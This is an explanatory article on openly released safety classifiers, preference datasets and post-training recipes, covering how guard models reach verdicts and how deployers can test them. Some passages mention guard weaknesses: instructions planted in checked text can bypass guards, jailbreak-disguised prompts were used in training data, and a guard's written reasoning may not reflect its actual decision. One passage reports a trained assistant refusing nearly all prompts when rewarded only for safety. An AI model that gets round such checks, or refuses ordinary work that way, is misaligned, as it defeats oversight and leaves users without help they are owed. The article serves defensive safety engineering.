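# Openly released safety classifiers, preference datasets and alignment recipes: how they work, who uses them, and whether they spread capabilities

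## What is published and what "open" means for each kind of tool

Some developers of large language models publish the tools they use to make those models safer. These include classifiers that screen what users type and what a model answers, datasets that record which of two answers people preferred, and complete instructions for turning a raw text predictor into an assistant. Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, a non-profit research institute) have all released such tools, and much of the material is free to download. But developers use the word "open" differently, so releases vary widely in what other developers may do with the material and what they can find out about it.

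### Where safety enters an assistant

To build an assistant, developers first pretrain a model to predict the next fragment of text across a very large collection of writing. The pretrained model continues text fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions or decline dangerous ones. Developers train it to do both in post-training, which covers all the training that follows. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and many go on to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Llama 2* (2023) describes RLHF as a process in which annotators choose which of two model outputs they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to make similar ones automatically. Developers then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

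This training can make the model itself safer. If annotators keep preferring a polite refusal to a plan for a bank robbery, the assistant becomes more likely to refuse. This tendency is stored in the model's parameters (its weights, the numbers that training adjusts), so any copy of them includes it.

Developers can also add safety from outside the assistant's model by using a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or answers as allowed or not under a safety policy. The software around the assistant acts on the label, for instance by blocking the answer or passing the conversation to a human reviewer. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how OpenAI both trains its models to respond safely and adds classifiers that check their inputs and outputs.

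There are practical reasons to want both safety training within the model and a check outside it. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to hide mace from airport security. The assistant refused in its final answer, but the reasoning it wrote beforehand described ways to conceal the spray. A product that displays such reasoning needs a check outside the model. Someone who downloads a model may get only the safety training. According to the model card (the documentation page released with a model) for Ai2's *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B*, the model has had limited safety training and comes without automatic filtering of its responses, so it can produce problematic outputs.

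### A guard model, a preference dataset and a recipe

Meta released Llama Guard, an early and much-copied guard model, on 7 December 2023. It is a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to judge text against a fixed list of harm categories, known as a taxonomy. *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) advised developers to check every input and output of their models against guidelines suited to the application, and offered Llama Guard as a ready-made way to do so. Meta trained it on a mix of publicly available datasets to detect common kinds of risky content that many developers would want to catch.

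A preference dataset supplies material for the inner layer. The best-known example is HH-RLHF (HH for "helpful and harmless"), which Anthropic began to publish in 2022. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain how they collected it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and saw two possible responses at each turn. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the more helpful and honest response. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more *harmful* response, to draw out the worst a model could do. Because these workers picked the worse response, anyone preparing the harmlessness data for training has to reverse their choices.

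Anthropic released the helpfulness half with the paper and the harmlessness half later, as it had promised. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) used the harmlessness half, about 42,000 comparisons, to train reward models.

A recipe is the data, code, settings and order of steps that another team needs to repeat a whole post-training run. Ai2 published one in November 2024, called Tülu 3. The paper *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) argues that data and recipes are the most important part of post-training and the least transparent. As evidence, it reports that on 20 November 2024 no developer of a top-50 model on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks assistants by users' votes, had released that model's post-training data.

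Ai2 further trained Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 models, in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and published nearly everything involved: the example answers, the preference pairs, the training and evaluation code, a tool for removing test questions from training data, and a copy of the model after each stage. The recipe targets knowledge recall, reasoning, mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat as well as safety.

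### Degrees of openness

*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes completeness from openness, which the word "open" often merges. Completeness is how many of 17 listed parts a maker releases, including the weights, training data, code, evaluation results and documentation. Openness is whether the licence on each part lets people use, change and pass it on without restriction. A maker can do well on one and badly on the other.

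The table below sorts releases mainly by completeness.

| Degree | What the maker supplies | What an outsider can do | What stays out of reach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free on application | Access through the maker's servers, for approved organisations | Submit content and act on the results | Running the tool privately, altering it, keeping it if access ends | OpenAI's child-safety image classifier |
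| Open-weight | Downloadable parameters | Run it on private hardware, test it, fine-tune it, keep a copy | Examining the training data, repeating the training | gpt-oss-safeguard |
| Weights plus data | Parameters and the examples used in training | Search the data for errors and bias, add or remove examples, train a different model on them | Repeating any stage whose data or code the maker withheld | Tülu 3, whose code is also public but whose base model has undisclosed data |
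| Fully open | Weights, training data, code and evaluations | Repeat the work from the start, or change one step and measure the effect | Little, apart from the computing power | Ai2's OLMo models |

"Free on application" is the weakest degree of openness, sometimes with good reason. OpenAI's classifier detects child sexual abuse material, and ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) notes that applicants must show they can review flagged images and report them to the responsible US clearing house. ROOST makes free software for online safety teams and worked with OpenAI on the launch.

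Once users have downloaded a tool's weights, the maker can no longer withdraw the tool or see how people use it, and users no longer have to send private conversations to another company's servers. But the weights alone are not enough to confirm the maker's claims about them. White and colleagues make this point about Open Model, the lowest of their three classes, which covers the weights, the architecture and basic documentation. Their middle class adds the code for training and testing, and only the top class adds the training data.

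Ai2 calls Tülu 3 fully open, which is fair for the post-training stage but not for the base model, Llama 3.1. The European Open Source AI Index, an independent project that rates such releases, credits Ai2 in its *Tülu* (2026) entry with an important effort to share its fine-tuning procedure. But the entry also records that nothing is known about Llama 3.1's pretraining data and that the Open Source Initiative has not approved the licence. A researcher can therefore trace a refusal back to the examples Ai2 used for safety training, but cannot find out whether something in the pretraining data also contributed.

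Openness is simpler for a dataset in one way, since there are no weights to withhold. It depends on whether the maker discloses how the labels were produced as well as releasing the data. HH-RLHF had few labeling rules to disclose, because Bai and colleagues mostly let the crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Anyone who reuses the data therefore inherits those workers' common sense, including its gaps.

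### What the licences allow

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard under Apache 2.0, a simple, standard software licence. Anyone may use, modify and redistribute the model, including in commercial products, provided they keep the copyright and licence notices.

Meta's community licences for its Llama models allow free use, with conditions. The *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) lets developers build commercial products, but anyone who distributes the models, or a product containing them, must display "Built with Llama", and all users must follow Meta's acceptable use policy. A company whose services had more than 700 million monthly users when the version came out needs a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. If a developer breaks the terms, Meta can end the agreement, and the developer must then delete the models.

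If a developer uses Llama models or their outputs to train another model and then distributes it, the Llama license requires that model's name to begin with "Llama". This applies even to developers who only used a Llama model to write training examples and never distributed one.

The terms also change from version to version. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the rights to that generation's multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) from individuals and companies based in the European Union, though people there may still use products that contain them. According to The Decoder's *Meta releases first multimodal Llama 4 models*, Meta attributed this to regulatory uncertainty around the EU's AI Act. A European firm using one generation of Llama tools might therefore have no right to use the next.

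Datasets tend to come under Creative Commons licences, designed for texts and images. The plain attribution licence, CC BY, permits any use with credit. The variants marked "NC" forbid commercial use, so a university group may train on the data, but a company building a product needs separate permission. White and colleagues would not count such data as open, because even their lowest class of openness requires that commercial use be allowed.

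A model can also accumulate restrictions from the other models used to make it. Tülu 3 is subject to the Llama 3.1 licence because it is built on Llama 3.1, and to Google's terms for Gemma and Alibaba's licence for Qwen because some of its training examples are outputs of those companies' models. By White and colleagues' standard, it would not reach even the lowest class, although its developers published far more than most do.

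Many releases have no licence. White and colleagues cite a count in which 65% of models and 72% of datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, had none. Without a licence, a cautious company has no clear permission to use the release.

### Why publish, and two reasons for doubt

The most immediate argument for publishing safety tools is that they are expensive to build. OpenAI explains that people must curate thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content by hand to train a conventional safety classifier, which then has to be retrained when the policy changes. A team of five adding a chatbot to its website probably can't afford this, though a large company can. Meta had such teams in mind when it spoke of levelling the playing field.

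Publication also lets outsiders check the work. Wu and colleagues ran 18 guard models on the same test and scored each by F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of flagged items that were harmful. On prompts, the original Llama Guard scored 40% and the best model 91%. Someone choosing a model could hardly learn this from the makers' own announcements, because each maker chooses its own tests. Bai and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers cannot deal convincingly with safety failures while knowledge stays inside separate organisations, and that sharing data is the easiest remedy. They also suggest that an independent body might one day build preference datasets, so that private companies would not be alone in deciding how AI systems should behave.

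Finally, a safer default may cost the adopter very little. Once the maker has paid for the labelling, another download costs almost nothing, and the smallest guard model that Wu and colleagues tested has only half a billion parameters. But a free tool can still be expensive to run. OpenAI reports that in some recent launches it devoted as much as 16% of its total computing power to safety reasoning.

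The benefits above stay mostly hypothetical if few developers build on these tools, and use is much harder to establish than release. Meta's 2023 announcement named twenty organisations as partners in its open safety work, including Microsoft, Nvidia and IBM, but a partner list does not show that any of them put Llama Guard into a product. Download counts are not much better evidence. Hugging Face has shown 6,030 downloads in a month for the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, which could reflect companies adapting it, students trying it out or automated scripts fetching it repeatedly.

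The other doubt is that alignment methods may make models more capable as well as safer, so that publishing them speeds up the development of the systems they were meant to restrain. There is direct evidence that these methods can make models more capable. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF lowered the performance of small models on standard language tests, a loss they call an "alignment tax", but improved the performance of their models of 13 and 52 billion parameters on tests without worked examples. RLHF also improved the programming of models already trained on code. A team that copies the whole Tülu 3 recipe for its safety training also gets a gain in mathematics. Between the SFT stage and the finished 8-billion-parameter model, the score on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 31.5 to 43.7, while the average safety score fell from 93.1 to 85.5, still well above the 75.2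 of Meta's own assistant built on the same base.

Bai and colleagues accepted that language models could do harm, but thought that nobody could make the same case against alignment data. Yet they also reported that training on such data makes large models more capable and easier to deploy, and a competitor can use the published data for that purpose. Whether this counts against publishing depends on how much others gained from the release and how soon they would have worked out the same methods themselves.

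## How an open guard model reaches a verdict

Most open guard models are themselves language models, usually small ones. A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, converts the logits into probabilities, and picks a likely token. Developers make a guard model by fine-tuning a language model until the likely next token after a piece of text is a label such as "safe", "unsafe", "yes" or "no".

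Guard models differ mainly in where the safety policy comes from. Llama Guard and most later guards learn a fixed taxonomy in training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy its user has written and reasons about it before answering. Mistral's Shieldstral takes one yes/no question and returns a number. The choice affects how long each verdict takes and how much a deployer (the company or person running the guard in a product) can change without retraining.

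### A fixed list of harms

The original Llama Guard is a Llama 2 model that Meta fine-tuned specifically to classify messages as safe or unsafe. Software around the assistant fills in a template and passes it to the guard. The template in Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* opens with an instruction to check the user's or the assistant's messages for unsafe content. It then lists the harm categories, followed by the conversation and rules for the answer. The guard must write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the content is unsafe, name the violated categories on the second.

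NVIDIA hosts the latest version, Llama Guard 4. In NVIDIA's example, the guard outputs "unsafe" and then "S9" for the prompt "how do I make a bomb?". S9 is the code for indiscriminate weapons, which include high-yield explosives as well as chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

Ordinary code then has to turn the guard's output into an action. The *Llama Guard* page of Mozilla.ai's developer documentation describes a rule under which the check fails if the output contains "unsafe" anywhere and passes otherwise. An empty or garbled answer would therefore pass, so a deployer who wants to block doubtful cases has to add a rule for them.

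A deployer can also use the probability the model assigns to its verdict. Meta converts the probability of the first token into a probability that the text is unsafe, and the deployer chooses the threshold above which the software acts. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

Developers can edit the category list because it is part of the prompt, and Meta tells them that they can adapt it. With Llama Guard 2, they can also include a full description of each category. But the guard was trained on examples that people had labelled under Meta's own categories. For a new category, it has to rely on its general language ability, and Meta's test results no longer apply. *Shieldstral* (2026), the paper on Mistral's guard, counts a guard as adaptive only if its makers intended users to change the policy at run time, and lists Llama Guard 4 as not adaptive.

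Meta kept the basic design through four generations and widened what it covers. Llama Guard 2 had 11 categories. Llama Guard 3 adopted the hazard list of MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. Microsoft's model catalogue entry *Llama Guard 3 8B* lists 14 categories and eight languages for the 8-billion-parameter version. Meta added one of the categories itself, abuse of tools that run code, but did not optimise the 1-billion-parameter version for it.

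In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.2 that accepts images, so that the guard could check a picture together with the accompanying text. The guard takes only one image per prompt, and Meta does not support its use on AI-generated images.

Llama Guard 4 is a 12-billion-parameter model that handles both text and images, and accepts several images at once. Meta made it by cutting down a much larger model, Llama 4 Scout. Each of Scout's mixture-of-experts layers has one block of parameters that processes every token, and sixteen more that a router chooses among. Meta deleted the sixteen and the router, kept the shared block, and did no further pretraining. It then trained what remained on data from the earlier text and image guards plus some new data, with about three text-only examples for every example with images.

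A deployer can run the guard on prompts, answers or both. Checking prompts stops a harmful request before the assistant starts answering, but it also blocks requests that the assistant would have handled safely. According to documentation that NVIDIA reproduces, Meta found in some internal tests that checking prompts reduced violations more than checking answers did, but also raised the refusal rate more.

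A guard model may lack the facts it needs to apply some of the 14 categories. A statement is defamatory under Meta's definition only if it is verifiably false, and a message about voting hours is harmful only if the hours are wrong. Meta advises deployers whose applications are highly sensitive to these harms to use a more complex system.

### One harm at a time, and refusals as well

Google took a narrower approach in *ShieldGemma* (2024), which describes guards of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters built on its Gemma 2 models. The prompt contains the text and a single written safety principle, such as a ban on hate speech, and the guard answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the text violates that principle. Software turns the probabilities of those two tokens into a score. For an overall verdict, the researchers scored the text for each harm and took the highest score. Because each harm has its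 own score, a deployer can set a different threshold for each, but must run the guard separately for every harm.

To build the training data, Google had Gemini write 100,000 prompts and prompt–answer pairs, then added 20,000 generated to be harder or more varied, and 14,000 from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Having people label all of them would have been expensive, so the researchers selected 15,000. They grouped similar texts together, used an earlier Gemma model to estimate how likely each text was to break a policy, and favoured those with estimates near 50%, where a human label would improve the guard most. They also kept a tenth of the texts the model was confident about, in case it was wrong. Three people labelled each selected text, and the majority label was used.

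The team trained on 10,500 of these examples, to match the original Llama Guard, and kept the rest for testing. It also used a language model to make extra copies of training examples that swapped one identity term, such as a nationality, for another but kept the same label. The team meant this to stop the guard from treating the mention of a group as a sign of harm.

ShieldGemma's training covers six harms, but *ShieldGemma* reports results for only four: sexually explicit material, dangerous content, harassment and hate speech. The test set had only 70 examples of violence and 40 of obscenity, which provide little evidence of how well the model detects either. Deployers can reword the principle because it is written in the prompt, and Mistral's paper lists ShieldGemma as adaptive. Google later released a 4-billion-parameter image guard, described in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025). It covers three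 harms and accepts both photographs and AI-generated images.

Neither Llama Guard nor ShieldGemma reports whether the assistant refused. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters with the question "How to kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. An assistant might explain how, or it might mistake the question for a violent one and decline. Both answers are harmless, so a guard that looks only for harm would miss the mistake. A team at Ai2 and two universities built WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter guard, on a Mistral model. It gives three yes/no answers: whether the request is harmful, whether the assistant refused, and whether the response is harmful. It does not name a category of harm, so a product cannot use its output to send self-harm cases to one team and fraud to another.

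Ai2 published the training data for WildGuard, which Meta did not do for Llama Guard. The data contains 48,783 prompts on their own and 37,976 prompts with responses. To make much of it, the researchers had GPT-4 write harmful requests on specific topics, along with harmless requests that look alarming. They then disguised both kinds with tactics from real jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. If they had disguised only the harmful requests, the guard could have learned to flag any disguised prompt as harmful. When they left the disguised prompts out of training, the guard's F1 score on such prompts fell from 85.5% to 77.1%.

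GPT-4 also supplied many of the labels. In a check of 500 items, Rao and colleagues found that it agreed with human annotators on 92% of labels for harmful prompts and 95% for refusals, but only 82% for harmful responses. WildGuard will have learned some of GPT-4's mistakes, especially about harmful responses.

### A third label for disputed cases

A guard that can answer only "safe" or "unsafe" must choose one even for content that different products may reasonably treat differently. Alibaba's Qwen team added a middle label, "controversial", in a family of guards with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines controversial content as content whose harmfulness depends on the context or the application. The deployer's software counts this content as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode.

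The prompt contains the policy, the categories, the conversation and the answer format. The guard outputs a severity and a category, and for responses it also reports whether the assistant refused. It has eight categories of harm, plus one for jailbreaks that applies only to prompts. Deployers who use a fixed set of categories adopt its developers' view of what counts as harm. For example, this guard's list includes "politically sensitive topics", which its developers define as the deliberate spread of demonstrably false information about government actions, historical events or public figures. Llama Guard 4 has only a narrower category for false information about how elections work.

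The Qwen team trained Qwen3Guard on 1.19 million examples, about 27% of them in Chinese and 22% in English. The examples came from both people and language models. The team paired dangerous prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that the guard would not associate the word "make" with harm. Assistants with safety training rarely write unsafe answers, so the team got these from pretrained models. It labelled the unlabelled data by majority vote among several Qwen models, and the resulting severity labels reached an F1 score above 0.9 on a human-annotated set.

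Very few examples carried the label "controversial", so the team had to create it:

1. It split the training data into two halves.
2. On one half it trained two classifiers with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one became strict and the other loose.
3. It ran both on the other half and marked as controversial every example on which they disagreed.
4. It swapped the halves and repeated the process.

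*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* contradicts itself on which proportions of safe and unsafe training examples make a classifier strict. It first reports that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, then describes the strict classifier as the one trained with extra safe examples. Whichever is right, the "controversial" label marks examples whose verdict flips when the training mix changes. This is a proxy for disagreement between people and may not always match it.

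The choice of mode has a large effect on scores. On ToxicChat, a test of real chatbot prompts with fairly permissive labels, a 4-billion-parameter version without the third label scored 71.1%. With the third label, the guard scored 80.9% in loose mode and 66.2% in strict mode. On Aegis, which has stricter labels, it scored 90.9% in strict mode and 75.3% in loose mode. The team's headline averages use the better mode for each test, but a deployer has to choose in advance, based on which mode is closer to the product's own rules.

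The team also used the guard to train an assistant, and the results support the case for labelling refusals. When the team rewarded a small Qwen model only for answers that the guard classified as safe, the model's refusal rate on a set of mostly harmful prompts rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. With a second version of the reward, which also scored helpfulness and penalised refusals, the refusal rate fell to 5.3%, and WildGuard still classified 98.1% of answers as safe.

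### Checking an answer as the assistant writes it

Chatbots usually show an answer while they are still generating it. If a guard needs the whole answer, the deployer must either withhold the answer until the guard has checked it or get the verdict after the user has read it. The deployer could run the guard again after every few words, but the guard would have to process the answer from the beginning each time, and the total computation would increase steeply with the answer's length.

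The streaming version of Qwen3Guard uses two small classifiers attached to the model's last layer instead of writing out a verdict. One classifies the user's prompt and the other classifies the assistant's response. The response classifier gives each new token a severity and a category as it arrives, without reprocessing earlier tokens, so software can cut the answer off partway through.

Training the token-level version of Qwen3Guard required a label for every token. People find it hard to agree on the exact word at which a response becomes harmful, so the Qwen team automated the labelling. They cut each unsafe response off after a given token and had several language models continue it many times. If the ordinary Qwen3Guard judged at least 85% of the continuations unsafe or controversial, that token became a candidate for the boundary. This check can place the boundary too early, because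 some models will continue an innocent opening in a harmful way, so a larger Qwen model also judged the truncated text without the continuations. The boundary was the first token flagged by both checks, and the team gave that token and every later one the label of the whole response.

The guard raises an alarm only when two tokens in a row look unsafe, so a single odd word doesn't stop an answer. In tests on 813 answers, the first alarm fell about 86% of the time in the sentence that human annotators had marked. When the text also included the assistant's reasoning, the guard caught the problem within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases, by which time a user might have read a paragraph. The streaming version scores about two points lower on average than the ordinary one because it classifies the text before the answer is complete.

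*NExT-Guard* (2026) proposes a streaming guard that needs no token-level labels. Its tests count an answer as unsafe if a guard flags it at any point, just as a product that cuts answers off would. Longer answers therefore give the guard more chances to raise a false alarm.

Wu and colleagues tested 18 guards and found that 14 did best on prompts, less well on final answers and worst on reasoning. Most makers had trained their guards only on prompts and final answers, although the Qwen team included some reasoning in its training data.

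### Reasoning over a policy the deployer writes

A conventional classifier learns a policy only from labelled examples, so it needs retraining when the policy changes. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, which is designed to take the policy itself as an input and comes in sizes of 20 and 120 billion parameters.

The deployer sends the model two texts, the policy and the content to check. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a label. If the label is wrong, the deployer can read the reasoning, find the clause that the model misapplied, reword it and try again. The policy doesn't have to be about safety in the usual sense. OpenAI's examples are finding posts about cheating on a gaming forum and finding fake reviews on a review site. Deployers can also start from a ready-made policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced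 a set of these for products that teenagers use.

OpenAI first developed the method for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI gave a reasoning model policies and content to label, and rewarded the model when its judgement matched that of human experts. This trained the model to apply whatever policy it is given, whereas a conventional classifier learns only one. The open models use the same approach and are fine-tuned from OpenAI's gpt-oss models. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) does not give the number of training examples.

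The main drawback of reasoning before a verdict is the delay. A language model needs a separate pass for each token it generates. After processing the input, a guard that answers with a single "yes" or "no" needs one pass, while one that writes 300 tokens of reasoning first needs about 300. In the model card for *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, OpenAI suggests that deployers set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high depending on the delay they can accept. It gives no timings, but warns that the model is hard to scale to all the content on a platform.

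OpenAI describes two ways it handles this with Safety Reasoner. It runs smaller, faster classifiers on everything and passes only what they flag to the reasoning model. In some cases it also runs the reasoning model in the background, so the user sees the answer without delay and the system steps in afterwards if it finds a problem. With this second method, the user can read some unsafe content before the system removes it.

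OpenAI has found that gpt-oss-safeguard can also be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples, and suggests that deployers consider training such a classifier for more complex risks. A model that reads a written policy is most useful to deployers who don't have those examples, or whose rules change too quickly for them to collect any.

It also makes many mistakes when it has to apply several policies at once. In an internal test, OpenAI supplied multiple policies together and counted a text as correct only if the model got every label right. The larger model did so for 46.3% of texts and the smaller for 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the gpt-oss models they came from and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. This scoring is harsh, since a model that was right 90% of the time on each of eight policies would get all eight right only 43% of the time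 if its errors were independent. Even so, a deployer with many policies has reason to test whether the model does better with one at a time.

The model's written reasoning is useful for finding faults in a policy, but it is not a reliable record of why the model chose a label. OpenAI did not train the reasoning directly and warns that it may contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the supplied policy.

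### One question and a score

Mistral released Shieldstral on 4 August 2026. It has 3 billion parameters and accepts text and images. According to Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, it runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. Like gpt-oss-safeguard, it takes its policy at run time, but it does not write out any reasoning.

Each request has three fields:

- **Instruct** sets the context and how strict to be. It can also define what counts as unsafe.
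- **Query** asks one yes/no question, such as "Does this content promote physical violence?"
- **Document** holds the material to check, which may be a prompt, a response, both together, or an image with or without text.

The software ignores every possible next token except "yes" and "no". It takes their logits, z_yes and z_no, and calculates a score between 0 and 1:

`s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))`

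Suppose the logits are 1.2 for "yes" and 0.4 for "no". Then exp(1.2) is about 3.32 and exp(0.4) about 1.49, so s is 3.32 divided by 4.81, or about 0.69. The software flags the content at Mistral's default threshold of 0.5, but not at a threshold of 0.8.

The score depends only on the gap between the two logits, which is 0.8 here. Passing a threshold of 0.5 takes any gap above zero, and passing a threshold of 0.8 takes a gap of about 1.39. ShieldGemma calculates its score the same way, but has two extra settings that can pull it towards 0.5. *ShieldGemma* reports results with both settings off, which makes its formula identical to Shieldstral's.

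The score measures how strongly the model favours "yes", and what "yes" means depends on the question. If a deployer asks "Is this image safe from violence?", a high score means that the image is safe. Mistral trained the model on both direct and reversed questions, so it should handle either, but the deployer's software must interpret the score according to the question used. Mistral also calls the score calibrated, which would mean that, for a direct question, about 69% of items scoring 0.69 break the rule. The benchmark results in *Shieldstral* use a threshold of 0.5, so a deployer who prefers 0.8 has to measure how the model performs at that threshold.

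Mistral trained the model on about 54.1 million samples: 45.2 million from public text datasets, 4.4 million that language models had rewritten, and 4.5 million with images. The public datasets use incompatible labels, so Mistral turned every label into a question. For example, a text that one dataset marks as hate speech becomes a document with the question "Does this message contain hate speech?" and the answer "yes". Mistral randomly varied the wording of the instructions and questions so that the model would not depend on particular phrases.

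Each of Mistral's 54.1 million samples is a question about a piece of content, and the same content can appear in many samples. Mistral also duplicated the samples with the answer "yes", rewording each copy, because "no" would otherwise have been far more common. The total is therefore not comparable with WildGuard's 86,759 items, most of which are distinct texts.

Contrastive pairs train the model to use the question. A model trained only on harmful content with the answer "yes" and harmless content with the answer "no" could ignore the question and look for harm in general. So Mistral paired the same harmful text with a question that fits it and one that does not. For the 4.4 million rewritten samples, a language model changed a harmless text to violate a chosen category but not a closely related one, and wrote a question about each category. In one example, the text encourages someone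 to set a building on fire while people are asleep inside. The right answer is "yes" to a question about physical violence and "no" to one about the related category.

Mistral measured the effect on a separate set of categories. Before any safety training, the base model never answered "yes" to a violation. After training on public data, it caught 46% of violations, and adding the rewritten samples raised this to 95%. But precision, the share of flagged items that were violations, fell from 90.8% to 75.9%. Mistral then blended the parameters of both trained versions with a small share of its general-purpose assistant. This raised precision to 92%, but the blend caught fewer violations (85.7%).

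This is good evidence that the model can apply new definitions of familiar harms, but weaker evidence that it can apply entirely new kinds of policy. Mistral wrote the test categories separately from the training ones, but 10 of the 12 broad groups have a loose counterpart in training, and the test examples were made with a similar rewriting method. The test also included nothing like OpenAI's example of fake reviews.

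The training also makes the model interpret questions literally. In Mistral's test, a text about kidnapping counts as a "no" when the question is about physical violence. A deployer who asks only about violence should expect the model to miss a kidnapping plan, and needs a separate or broader question to catch it.

### What a deployer can change

The table compares what deployers can adjust without further training. All six guards have downloadable weights, so a team with suitable data and skills can also fine-tune them, subject to their licences.

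| Guard | What it returns | What a deployer can change | What the maker fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | "Safe" or "unsafe" with category codes, or a score from the first token | The threshold, and which categories the prompt lists | The 14 categories in its training |
| ShieldGemma | A score for one harm | The threshold for each harm, and the wording of the principle | Training on six harms, mostly in English |
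| WildGuard | Three yes/no answers | Which answers to act on | The definitions of harm and refusal |
| Qwen3Guard | One of three severities, a category, and whether the assistant refused | Strict or loose mode, and which categories to act on | The categories and where "controversial" begins |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Reasoning and a label | The whole policy, and the reasoning effort | Text only, and slow |
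| Shieldstral | A score for one question | The question, the instruction and the threshold | One question per run, with no explanation |

A gaming forum might want to remove posts that sell cheating software. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard have no setting for this and would probably label most of the posts harmless. The forum could add a category to Llama Guard's prompt, but the model might not apply it correctly. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the forum could write a page of rules that distinguishes selling a cheat from complaining about one. With Shieldstral, it would have to fit that distinction into a question and a short instruction, but it would get answers fast enough to check every post.

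The trade-off changes when a site has many rules. A site with twenty rules would need twenty short Shieldstral runs for each post. It could instead give all twenty to gpt-oss-safeguard in one long run, with the risk of error seen in OpenAI's multiple-policy test. Llama Guard checks all its categories in a single short run, which makes it a strong choice if those categories match the site's needs.

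All these guards process the suspect text as part of their own prompt, so a user can plant instructions in it aimed at the guard, and being able to change the policy does not prevent this. The documentation NVIDIA reproduces warns that such attacks may bypass Llama Guard 4 and points to a separate Meta model for detecting them.

It also gives the deployer more work. Meta wrote the definitions behind Llama Guard and tested the model against them. A deployer who writes a new policy for gpt-oss-safeguard or a new question for Shieldstral also has to test the model on it, because the maker's published scores were for different rules.

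## Choosing a guard model and testing it before use

One 2026 comparison of guard models ranks gpt-oss-safeguard joint first, and another ranks it second from last. Deployers can use published scores to draw up a shortlist, but they need to test those models on their own product's messages to choose one.

### Four measures of accuracy

A guard can miss a harmful text or flag a harmless one. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) in a number that is high only when both are high:

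`F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)`

Suppose 100 of 1,000 messages are harmful, and a guard flags 120 messages, 80 of them harmful. Its recall is 80%, its precision 67% and its F1 73%. It also flags 40 of the 900 harmless messages, a false-positive rate of 4.4%. Some testers instead report specificity, the share of harmless messages that pass (95.6% here).

F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may not suit a particular product. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, advises social platforms and creative tools to favour specificity and clinical or child-safety systems to favour recall.

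Precision also depends on what share of the test items are harmful. If half are, most of a guard's flags can be correct even if it often flags harmless items. In a product where harmful content is rare, most of the same guard's flags will be false positives.

### Testing on the product's own messages

The deployer should write the policy first, because every later label depends on it. It should cover what the product forbids, what it allows even though it may look forbidden, and how to treat borderline cases. The policy that Artificial Analysis wrote for gpt-oss-safeguard is a usable template. It lists nine kinds of harm and distinguishes requests for help with harm from mentions of a sensitive topic in education, news, fiction or prevention. It also gives six examples, including that asking how to build a pipe bomb breaks the policy but asking about the deadliest terrorist attacks in history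 does not.

The next step is to collect real messages, or pilot messages if the product has not launched, and have people label a sample under the policy. If two people label some of the same messages, their disagreements show where the policy is unclear.

A random sample of traffic usually contains too few harmful messages to measure recall well. If 1% of traffic is harmful, 1,000 random messages will include about ten harmful ones, and each one the guard misses lowers its measured recall by about ten points. The deployer should use a random sample to measure the false-positive rate and a separate collection of harmful messages, taken from user reports and moderators' decisions, to measure recall. With 200 harmful messages and a recall near 85%, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points either way. With 3,000 harmless messages and a false-positive rate near 1%, it is about 0.4 points.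 The harmful messages should not come only from those that one candidate guard has already flagged, because that guard would then look better than it is.

Comparing three or four candidates is enough. OpenAI suggests its own reasoning guard for subjects too nuanced for small classifiers, or when explainable labels matter more than speed. Deployers should run each candidate as its maker documents, using the maker's template for a model with a fixed taxonomy and their own policy for a model that accepts one.

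The deployer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, sets each guard's threshold to match that rate on half of the labelled messages, and compares the guards' recall on the other half. This is fairer than comparing the guards at their default settings, which may differ in strictness.

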